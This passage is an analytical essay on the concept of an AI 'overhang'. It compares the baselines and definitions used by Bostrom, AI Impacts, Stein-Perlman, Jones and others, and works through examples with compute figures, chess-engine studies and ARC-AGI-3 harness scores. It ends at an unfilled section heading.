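# What an AI overhang is measured against: baselines and ambiguity in the concept

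## What a claim of overhang compares

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is a gap between the actual level of some quantity, usually computing power, and a higher level the writer believes is within reach. A writer might argue, for example, that AI companies could build a system with a hundred times more computing power than any they have built, and that AI could therefore improve in one sudden jump. Such claims appear in arguments about how fast AI will advance and about whether a pause (a halt to some or all AI development, whether by law, by agreement or by a developer's own choice) would only make the later advance more abrupt.

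A claim of overhang compares an actual level with a higher baseline, but speakers usually name only the actual level and leave the listener to guess the baseline. At least four baselines are in use: what is technically feasible, what a rational investor would spend, what would happen if a trend continued, and what would have happened without a pause. These can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether there is an overhang.

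### The basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP means a one followed by 25 zeros. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) describes compute as the main input of a frontier lab (a company that develops the most advanced AI) and as something physical, made up of specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them.

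A training run is the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. The same chips can often do both, but training takes far more of them. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a blog post by Zach Stein-Perlman, guessed that OpenAI needed about 10,000 chips to train GPT-4 and that about 8 would be enough to run it. If so, the chips that trained the model could afterwards run about 1,250 copies of it at once. The reader also expected the ratio to grow, since a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

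The compute used to train notable AI systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments. Most of this growth came from higher spending. A dollar buys only about 1.35 times more compute each year, so a lab with a fixed budget would have fallen far behind the trend.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example from a 2010 report by a council of science advisers to the US president. According to the report, computers could solve a benchmark problem in production planning 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

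Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. Other writers use a different starting point. Gan, following the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models a takeoff that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects this to take a year and a half at full speed. Overhangs are relevant to this debate because anything ready for use when takeoff begins could shorten it.

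### Four blanks and a formula

A complete claim of overhang answers four questions:

- Which quantity is below the level it could have? Candidates include the compute in the largest training run, the number of copies of a model that existing chips could run, and the performance that programmers get out of a fixed amount of compute.
- Which actor could close the gap? One lab, a government and the owners of all the world's chips, acting together, can reach very different levels.
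- How much time does the actor get? A lab can rent chips within weeks, while a new chip factory takes years.
- Against which baseline does the speaker measure?

Once a speaker has filled the blanks, the size of the overhang is a matter of arithmetic:

$$\text{gap} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{reference level}}{\text{actual level}}\right)$$

The result is in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A gap of 1 means that the reference level is ten times the actual one, and a gap of 2 means a hundred times. Zero means no gap, and a negative number means that the actual level is already above the reference. Stein-Perlman's post suggests measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. Because the scale is logarithmic, the contributions of separate causes can be added. The speed-up in production planning, for example, was 7.6 orders of magnitude, with 3.0 from hardware and 4.6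 from algorithms. Gaps are also easy to convert into time. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by one order of magnitude in about 20 months.

### One lab, several answers

Suppose a lab's largest training run used 1e25 FLOP, and all the world's suitable chips, working together for a hundred days, could complete a run of 1e28 FLOP. Suppose also that a lab concerned only with profit would choose a run of 5e25 FLOP, and that a trend line fitted to past years' data predicts 5e24 FLOP for today.

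| Baseline | Reference level (FLOP) | Gap | At fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is technically feasible | 1e28 | 3.0 | about five years of growth |
| What a rational investor would spend | 5e25 | 0.7 | about 14 months of growth |
| What a continued trend predicts | 5e24 | −0.3 | lab is six months ahead |

An engineer who counts chips will report a huge overhang here, an investor will report a modest one, and a forecaster will report none and say the lab is ahead of schedule. None of them is wrong, and further measurement of the lab would not settle their disagreement. Using a world without a pause as the baseline adds nothing in this case, because nobody has paused, so that world is the actual one and the gap is zero.

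The other blanks also change the answer. The engineer got 3.0 by implicitly replacing the lab with an actor that controls all the world's chips, which no single lab does. If the lab had one chip in a hundred, its feasible run would be 1e26 FLOP and the gap would shrink to 1.0. In ten days instead of a hundred, the world's chips could do only 1e27 FLOP, which would reduce the engineer's gap to 2.0. A long enough period can also produce an overhang for a lab that never raises its budget. At the rate in the *International AI Safety Report*, chips would become cheap enough over ten years for that lab to afford a run about 20 times larger, a gap of 1.3.

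Changing the quantity being measured perhaps has the largest effect. Suppose the lab already trains on every chip it can get, so its largest run can't grow. If the ratio guessed above for GPT-4 also holds for the lab's model, the same chips can run 1,250 copies once training ends. Measured in copies, the gap from a single working system is 3.1 orders of magnitude.

### How the definitions in use fill the blanks

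In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) reported that when he asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they gave different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept useless, mainly because human-level AI might need very little hardware if the methods were good enough. He asked an unspecified number of friends informally, so their answers can't show how common each meaning is, but even a few conflicting answers show that the term is ambiguous. Published definitions differ at least as much as his friends' answers did.

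Bostrom's hardware overhang concerns inference. It exists if, when somebody creates human-level software, there is already enough computing power to run a great many copies of it very fast. The actor is whoever holds the software, and they have time to rent or buy existing machines but not to build new factories. The baseline is technical feasibility. Bostrom also points out that the room for expansion depends on how much computing power the first program needs. A program that first runs on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that already fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to expand. He applies the same idea to written content that a new system could absorb, such as the internet, and to ready-made improvements to algorithms.

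The article *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), in the philosophy journal *Think*, describes how such a gap might arise. In its scenario, chips get cheaper for decades while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time researchers find them, cheap hardware is everywhere, and AIs that copy themselves across it could soon outnumber people.

A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion doubted that the hardware would still be idle when a project reached human-level AI. If more hardware is cheap and helpful, the participant argued, the project would surely have bought it already. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline rather than from different expectations about future hardware, since Bostrom asks what a project could run while the participant asks what a sensible project would already have been running.

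AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term much as Bostrom does. An overhang means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does, so the first such system would soon be followed by many others. AI Impacts contrasts this with a world in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a time. The definition refers to hardware that "can be diverted" to AI but doesn't specify who would divert it, and most of that hardware presumably belongs to people who are using it for something else. A thousand copies could appear within a week or take several years, depending on whether those owners can be paid or forced to give it up.

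LessWrong's wiki entry defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Both this definition and the AI Impacts one can be written as the compute available divided by the compute that one system needs. In the scenario where chips become cheap before the software is ready, the numerator has grown over many years. A new algorithm shrinks the denominator, which can happen in the time it takes to publish a paper.

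Stein-Perlman's own proposal measures training instead of inference. He suggested that the best candidate for a standard definition would measure a compute overhang by how much labs could "quickly" enlarge the biggest training runs. Six months later, in *Cruxes for overhang*, he specified the leading labs and what they could quickly do "if they wanted to and were allowed to". These conditions set aside a lab's own reluctance and legal limits, which makes the definition suitable for discussing a cap on training runs. In a reply to a commenter he added that how much hardware a lab could use matters for forecasts and decisions, and the global supply does not. On this view, the gap in the invented example is 1.0, not the engineer's 3.0.

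This kind of overhang can exist without the kind that AI Impacts defined in 2018, and vice versa. A lab that already trains on every chip it can obtain has no overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, yet it may be able to run a thousand copies of the resulting model. Or a law might hold training runs to a hundredth of what labs could manage, which is a gap of 2.0 in Stein-Perlman's sense, before anyone has written the software for powerful AI, when there is nothing to copy. A reply on the AI Impacts blog acknowledged that people have used "overhang" to mean that inference takes little compute, but suggested that this use had become less common. It also granted that when inference takes little compute, a single training run could take the world from nobody having a certain capability to everyone with a copy of the model having a great deal of it.

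### Before and after human-level AI

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post proposed splitting the term into two, one for before and one for after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability in all areas. The commenter wanted the split because Bostrom had discussed takeoff as following AGI, but later writers, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, let takeoff begin earlier, and the meaning of "overhang" had shifted too.

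A pre-AGI compute overhang exists to the degree that researchers could invent an algorithm that leads to AGI before training runs reach the largest size attainable at short notice. The commenter thought this might already be the case for either of two reasons. Current algorithms, with some obvious adjustments, might be enough to reach AGI with less effort than a Manhattan Project. Or current algorithms might fall short, but researchers might have a realistic chance of finding insights that would make AGI possible with less than that effort.

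This resembles Stein-Perlman's definition, except that he divides the largest attainable run by the largest actual run, while the commenter in effect divides it by the run that AGI would require. If the largest attainable run is 1e28 FLOP and the largest actual run is 1e25, Stein-Perlman's gap is 3.0 orders of magnitude, whatever AGI needs. The pre-AGI gap is 1.0 if AGI needs 1e27 FLOP and −2.0, meaning no overhang, if it needs 1e30. Since nobody knows what AGI needs, nobody can calculate the pre-AGI gap, and people who assert it are making a forecast.

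The post-AGI version concerns the room for improvement that remains once AGI exists. After another reader said the first wording made no sense, the commenter restated it as a gap in intelligence. The gap is between what people get out of the compute with which they first build AGI and what the AGI could get out of the same compute after a few rounds of improving its own software. The hardware stays fixed, but algorithmic efficiency might jump. The formula is hard to apply here because intelligence has no agreed unit. One could instead measure the gap by how much more compute the original software would have needed to do equally well, although for a sufficiently large improvement, no amount may be enough.

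The two versions can support opposite conclusions. If AGI turns out to be very near, that counts in favour of a pre-AGI overhang, since it suggests that moderately larger runs of current algorithms might be enough. For the post-AGI version, the commenter thought that an earlier AGI straightforwardly means a smaller overhang. That inference seems less secure than the commenter made it sound, because an AGI that arrives early has had less algorithmic research behind it, and its software may have more room for improvement. But someone who accepts the inference and says "shorter timelines reduce the overhang" will seem to contradict someone who says that short timelines would show we are already in one. Both may be right, because they are talking about different versions.

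### Gaps in the use of AI

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses a related phrase, "capability overhang", in a different sense, to mean the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. This overhang depends on use, so it would remain even if training runs stopped growing, and it would shrink as people learned to do more with the systems they have. Three days later, in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, also for OpenAI, Osborne (2026) described the gap as one between those who take advantage of AI tools and everybody else. This makes other people's use the reference level. If even the heaviest users exploit only a small part of what the systems can do, everyone else could catch up with them and most of the first gap would remain.

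Set side by side, the definitions agree on little beyond the existence of a gap. "Unstated" marks a blank that the definition leaves open.

| Definition | Quantity | Actor | Time allowed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Copies and speed of human-level AI | Holder of the software | Short, before new factories | Existing hardware |
| AI Impacts | Copies of powerful AI systems | Unstated | As soon as the software exists | Existing hardware |
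| LessWrong | Efficiency with which algorithms use hardware | Unstated | Unstated | What new algorithms achieve |
| Stein-Perlman | Compute in the largest training runs | Leading labs | "Quickly" | What a lab could use if willing and allowed |
| Pre-AGI version | Training compute beyond what AGI needs | Unstated | Short | Largest attainable run |
| Post-AGI version | Intelligence from fixed compute | AGI improving its own software | A few rounds of improvement | A more efficient design |
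| OpenAI | Value obtained from AI | Most people, businesses and countries | Unstated | What current systems can do |
| Osborne | Use of AI tools | People and countries that use them less | Unstated | Those who already take advantage |

Most of these baselines are versions of technical feasibility. Definitions by Andy Jones and Jeffrey Heninger would add further rows. Jones's baseline is what a rational investor would spend, and Heninger's is the world without a pause.

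Some uses of the word do not fit the table. Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post listed seven things that people had used "overhang" to express, and expected to have forgotten others. Several are gaps, such as the difference between the compute needed to build an advanced system and the compute needed to run it. The list also includes how visible AI research is to outsiders, and how likely controls on compute are to change the course of that research. These last two are not gaps between two levels, so a listener cannot work out how large they are.

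Stein-Perlman advised people to define the term every time they use it or stop using it. The title of his post refers to the forum users' habit of declaring a word taboo so that people have to say what they mean by it. He considered fixing one standard definition but preferred the ban. His own candidate definition suggests that he was right. It specifies the quantity, and the later post specifies the actor, but "quickly" could mean a month or two years, and it is unclear whose chips and money a willing lab may count on. In *Cruxes for overhang* he set aside sudden increases in funding as a separate topic. Under the same definition, a lab limited to its own chips could stand at 1.0, while one that may first raise money and rent everyone else's could stand close to 3.0.

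## Technical feasibility as the baseline

"Technically feasible" can mean what a lab could do next month with the methods it already has, or what the laws of physics would let a perfect engineer do. People who measure an overhang against feasibility seldom say which they mean. At least four grades are worth separating:

- known methods on the hardware that one lab can obtain
- known methods on all the suitable hardware in the world
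- methods that nobody has yet but that researchers could easily find
- the best methods that physics allows

### From one lab to the laws of physics

The invented lab from the previous section, whose largest run used 1e25 FLOP, has a gap of 1.0 orders of magnitude under the first grade and 3.0 under the second. These figures don't account for whether anybody would pay for runs of that size.

Better methods get more out of each FLOP. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes as a model's computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the compute, the lab's effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips. Suppose the "easy to find" methods are those researchers would discover in one more year at their usual pace. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains include factors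 of 3 and 16, which would widen the gap from 3.0 orders of magnitude to 3.5 or 4.2.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note that draws on work by Tom Davidson and Houlden, estimates the physical limits. Its software estimate starts from the human brain, which Forethought estimates uses about 1e24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. Forethought guessed that GPT-6 would need 1e29 FLOP to train, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a FLOP is equally useful in both, the brain learns about 5 orders of magnitude more efficiently than the model. Davidson and Houlden add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to allow for improvements on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be much better, and evolution searches blindly.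 The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Forethought measures chips against Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. At about ten erasures per FLOP, the limit allows 3e19 FLOP per joule, while today's chips achieve about 1e13. That leaves room for efficiency to improve by about 6 orders of magnitude, though only 2 seem reachable with the current kind of chip. Running more chips could add another 5 orders of magnitude of compute, because AI chips use only 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that might rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures.

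| What counts as feasible | Reference level (effective FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods, one lab's hardware | 1e26 | 1.0 |
| Known methods, all existing hardware | 1e28 | 3.0 |
| One more year of discoveries, all existing hardware | 3e28 to 1.6e29 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| Best possible software, all existing hardware | 1e40 | 15 |
| Best possible software and chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | 1e51 | 26 |

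The last two rows are very uncertain. If Forethought had guessed 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 instead of 1e29, its range for software would be 7 to 13 rather than 9 to 15. Even at 7, the gap to the best possible software would be 10 orders of magnitude, far more than the gap to all the world's chips.

These rows also don't specify how much time the actor gets. At 3x a year, researchers would need 25 years to gain 12 orders of magnitude, and at 16x they would need 10. Progress may slow, though, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. In the model behind the reference scenarios in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), research productivity without help from AI is proportional to the square of the distance left to the frontier. Halfway there, researchers are a quarter as productive as at the start. The square is an illustrative choice, and Burtsev's frontier is specific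 to one research paradigm, so a new architecture could push it outwards.

### If any method counts

Stein-Perlman's objection in *Taboo "compute overhang"* applies to people who say that there is an overhang because enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He put it in a few lines. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Whether hardware is enough for human-level AI depends on the methods that run on it.
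2. Someone who says only that enough hardware exists has placed no limit on the methods.
3. With arbitrarily good methods, developers could train human-level AI on very little hardware.
4. The world has much more than a little hardware, and has had it for years.
5. So the statement is almost always true, and no forecast or decision depends on it.

Premises 2 and 4 are implicit in what he wrote. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Forethought's figures support. If the best methods are 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, training a human-level AI would take between 1e14 and 1e20 FLOP. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) counts an H100, a widely used AI chip, as about 1e15 FLOP per second, so a single chip would need between a tenth of a second and 28 hours. Some minimum must exist, since no program could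 make a pocket calculator do a scientist's work, but the argument only requires that minimum to be well below the hardware that exists. If Forethought's upper figure were too low by a factor of a million, the training run would take 1e26 FLOP, a hundredth of what the world's chips can do in the invented example.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. Somebody who hopes to prevent human-level AI forever by limiting hardware should care whether one chip would be enough in principle, because if it would, the limits can only delay it. But the length of the delay depends on when researchers find the methods, which the statement about hardware leaves out.

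A defender of the concept gains more by rejecting premise 2. Someone who says that enough hardware exists probably means enough for methods similar to today's. With that limit, the claim could be false and people could argue about it with evidence, but the speaker would have to say which methods count.

### One easy insight away

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post agreed that the concept is useless unless one can talk about the probability of finding better methods. The commenter said the useful question is whether we might be "one/a few easy-to-find insight(s) away" from building AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs so far. The commenter granted that this is fuzzy, because even somebody who knew every possible design for AGI would not know how long researchers would take to think of one.

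Estimating the chance requires knowing how often large insights occur, how hard they are to find, and how large an insight AGI would need.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

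Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, counted in orders of magnitude, to two changes. The switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Both figures are extrapolations to the training runs of 2023, and the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters.

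If these figures are right, one insight in eleven years produced a gain of more than a factor of 100. That frequency suggests a chance of about 9% a year, but a single event is very weak evidence. If such insights arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one every two years to one every four centuries.

The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in the openly available models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original papers' experiments used. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with eight H100s. The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4e19 FLOP, 1/250,000 of the compute in the hypothetical lab's largest run. These figures leave out failed experiments and unpublished ideas, so the whole search took more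 compute. An idea that takes little compute to test may also be hard to think of.

A great idea may also be hard to recognise when tested at a small scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. A team that tries out a great idea on a few chips might see an unremarkable improvement and drop it.

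Nobody knows how large an insight would be needed to build AGI. If AGI needs 1e30 FLOP with known methods and the world's chips can supply 1e28, one insight that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 would be enough. If it needs 1e36, it would take four such insights. So the chance that AGI is one easy insight away is a meaningful quantity, but the evidence hardly constrains it.

### Chess programs on old computers

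Researchers can measure some of these gaps in hindsight by testing a later method at the speed of an earlier machine. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post from August 2020, did this for chess. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 purpose-built chess chips, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The post estimates how small a computer would have been enough to do this with Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016.

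The experiment simulated old machines on a modern one by restricting how many positions Stockfish could examine. In 10,000 simulated matches, Stockfish played against slower versions of itself and against older programs. The experiment then converted the number of positions into processor speed, and processor speed into a year. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, about 2850 on the Elo scale of playing strength, at 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 running at 100 MHz, a desktop processor from 1994, could do 70 million. This suggests that a home computer with the right program could have played as well as Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish and the programs of the time was slightly more than ten years, or 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of compute.

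*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, published by the same author in July 2021, revised the dates using measurements of how fast Stockfish itself runs on old processors. It estimated that a home computer running Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level in 1997, rather than 1994. Programs actually available for home computers reached that level around 2006, which still leaves a gap of about nine years. These estimates remain uncertain because the match between speeds and years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few, and the first simulation gave the program a fixed amount of memory that very old machines may not have had.

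Nobody could have measured this gap in 1997, because Stockfish 8 was still 19 years away. Home computers had no unused ability to play like Kasparov when measured against the methods known at the time, but plenty when measured against the methods programmers eventually found. Whether those methods were easy to find is debatable, but two decades of work by many people suggests that finding them took more than one quick insight.

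The results also show that poor hardware limits the gains from better methods. Halving the compute lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 Elo points near the top of the range, but by 335 near the bottom. The author guessed that even future programs would gain less than 3 orders of magnitude on such slow machines. That is far below Forethought's 12, though Forethought was estimating the compute needed to train a model, while the chess study measures the compute needed to run a program. The author also expected future algorithms to get 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware in AI generally, but this is a guess based on one game. Even within chess, the neural network program Leela Chess Zero did worse on slow machines than Stockfish.

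### How fast the baseline moves

A claim about what is feasible goes out of date as methods improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Barnett uses a factor of 3, from the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. At that rate, a result that needs 1e26 FLOP today will need about 4e23 in five years.

Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of ability, based on models from 2023 to 2025. That minimum fell by a median of 16x a year across levels, and by 60x a year in an average weighted by the author's judgement. At 16x a year, a result that needs 1e26 FLOP today will need about 1e20 in five years, which one H100 can perform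 in a day.

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper covered only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, and its data ended in 2023. MIRI's estimate includes the later phases of training and concerns catch-up progress, meaning how efficiently developers can repeat what somebody has already done. In a discussion of the post, its author and Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress.

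*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate between these. It puts the results of 38 benchmarks on one scale and looks at the most capable models of each period. Its central estimate is 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. Separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute required families of models that differ only in size, and only three had enough data. One family implies 4x a year and another 20x.

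| Estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Compute needed in five years for a result that takes 1e26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, AI tasks in general | 2x | 3e24 |
| Barnett, from the 2024 paper | 3x | 4e23 |
| Ho and colleagues, central figure | 6x | 1e22 |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 1e20 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 1e17 |

After five years, annual rates of 3x and 16x give answers that differ by 3.6 orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap between the invented lab's largest run and a run on all the world's chips. So two people who agree on today's hardware and methods can still disagree by that much about what will be feasible by then.

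There are reasons to doubt the figures at the bottom of the table. Developers tune models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Small models often learn from the outputs of large ones, so a result may only be possible with little compute because somebody has already trained a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues also found that efficiency gains depend on scale. They estimate a gain of about 3,400x between 2012 and 2023 for runs of around 1e22 FLOP, but perhaps only 20x for runs of 1e16. If that pattern holds, progress should slow as the required compute falls, and the compute needed for a result that takes 1e26 FLOP today may never fall as far as a constant yearly factor suggests.

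Even the rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the same models' advantage over a slightly older type of Transformer stays constant at a factor of 2.

### A finished model

People also use feasibility as the baseline for existing models when they say that a model can do more than its users get out of it. This baseline depends heavily on which conditions count as normal, as two scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On the same day in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A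 harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines, among other things, how much of its earlier work the model can still access.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, a technique called compaction. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at a lower setting, but the setting explains little of the difference. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter score was still 98.6%. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% result.

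Astra scores 62.7% with the Standard harness, so more than a third of the achievable score goes unused if that harness is considered normal. If the Provider Adapter is considered normal instead, none of the score goes unused, because 62.7% is then Astra's score with part of its memory removed.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies' models, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI had argued for the other choice two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once researchers let it keep its reasoning and turned on compaction. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, already use both settings. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but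 ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this result.

The Standard harness makes sense for comparing companies, but OpenAI's choice seems better for a claim about what users leave unused, since people who use Astra in ChatGPT already have the settings on. A programmer who connects to the model without those settings, however, leaves some of its ability unused.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, Astra's score was about 8 times Sol's, rather than the 13 times those reports implied.

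The best score anyone has obtained from a model is only a lower bound on what it can do. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. On harder tasks than these, such tools might reveal ability that neither of the other harnesses brings out. The reference level for a finished model can therefore rise long after its release, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did when OpenAI changed two settings.

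## What a rational investor would spend as the baseline

Many technically feasible training runs would lose money. Measuring an overhang against what a rational investor would spend excludes those runs, so the baseline is the largest run that would still be worth its price. For the invented lab, using this baseline reduced the gap from 3.0 orders of magnitude to 0.7.

### One per cent of the budget

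Andy Jones argued from this baseline in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020) that companies could build far more powerful systems than they had so far. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, then the largest neural network anybody had trained. Jones defined an overhang as a situation where people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but haven't, because nobody has realised it's possible. Once somebody realises this and builds it, the system turns out far more capable than everyone expected. He worried that the world was already in this situation, and that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

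His argument went roughly like this:

1. GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value.
2. Training it took about $5m of compute and maybe another $10m in salaries.
3. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20bn a year on research and development and another $20bn on capital investment, very roughly $100bn in all.
4. A run 100 times larger might cost $1bn or more, about 1% of that sum.
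5. Investors already made bets of this size on slower technologies. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, was raising $2bn at a time.
6. So the only thing missing was for executives to stop treating language models as blue-sky research and start asking how soon they would turn a profit.

The estimate also depends on what compute costs. Jones measured compute in PFLOPS-days, the work of a machine that performs 1e15 operations a second for one day. The $5m figure for GPT-3 implies about $1,000 per PFLOPS-day, based on a $10,000 Nvidia V100 chip used for a year. He thought Nvidia's market power accounted for much of this price. The figure also leaves out the V100's tensor cores, circuits that speed up the arithmetic of neural networks. A consumer graphics card with such circuits cost about $1,000, which works out to $25 per PFLOPS-day. He suspected other bottlenecks would keep anyone from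 reaching $25, and treated it as a lower bound.

GPT-3 took 3,640 PFLOPS-days to train. For $1bn, an investor could buy a run about 275 times larger (2.4 orders of magnitude) at $1,000 per PFLOPS-day, or 11,000 times larger (4.0 orders of magnitude) at $25. Jones settled on a factor of 100 to 1,000 in the very near term.

He also went through what might stop a larger run even if the money were there. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

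| Possible obstacle | Why it might matter | Jones's view |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Earlier research expected the GPT trend to break down near 10,000 PFLOPS-days | Perhaps only true of models that read short passages |
| Length of text | GPT-3 reads 2,048 tokens at a time, and the cost grows with the square of the length | Solvable, but maybe not within months |
| Training data | A run 1,000 times larger needs about 10 trillion tokens | Unlikely to matter, since existing books alone hold more |
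| Networking | 500,000 chips would have to work together instead of 500 | Possibly serious, and slow to fix |
| Chip supply | GPT-3 used chips worth 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales | Several runs 100 times larger could exhaust the supply |
| Competition | Nothing like a patent protects a trained model, so rivals could drive profits to zero | Minor while there is so much human work to replace |
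| Running costs | A model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 per page of output | Still cheap |

The first row matters most for the size of the gap. If returns had collapsed at 10,000 PFLOPS-days, a sensible investor would have stopped at less than three times GPT-3's compute, and the overhang would have been 0.4 orders of magnitude however much cash Google had. A reply to the post pointed out that the prediction was very vague about where the breakdown would come, anywhere between 10,000 and 1,000,000 PFLOPS-days, and that GPT-3 showed no sign of it yet.

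Nine months later, a reader noted that nobody had announced a training run anywhere near 100 times the size of GPT-3's. Jones agreed that "reality has substantially undershot my fears" and called his own post shrill. He still saw a substantial chance of a run ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase was very unlikely in that time. He thought he had been wrong to take his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical, since he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

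He did not withdraw the claim of an overhang. AI projects could still run on vastly larger budgets, so in that sense the gap was still orders of magnitude wide, but persuading the people who held those budgets had proved much harder than he expected. He could consistently keep the claim after the forecast failed, because the size of a gap is little guide to how soon anybody will close it. For the same reason, we can't use the failed forecast to judge whether the gap was real.

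### Why had nobody paid for it?

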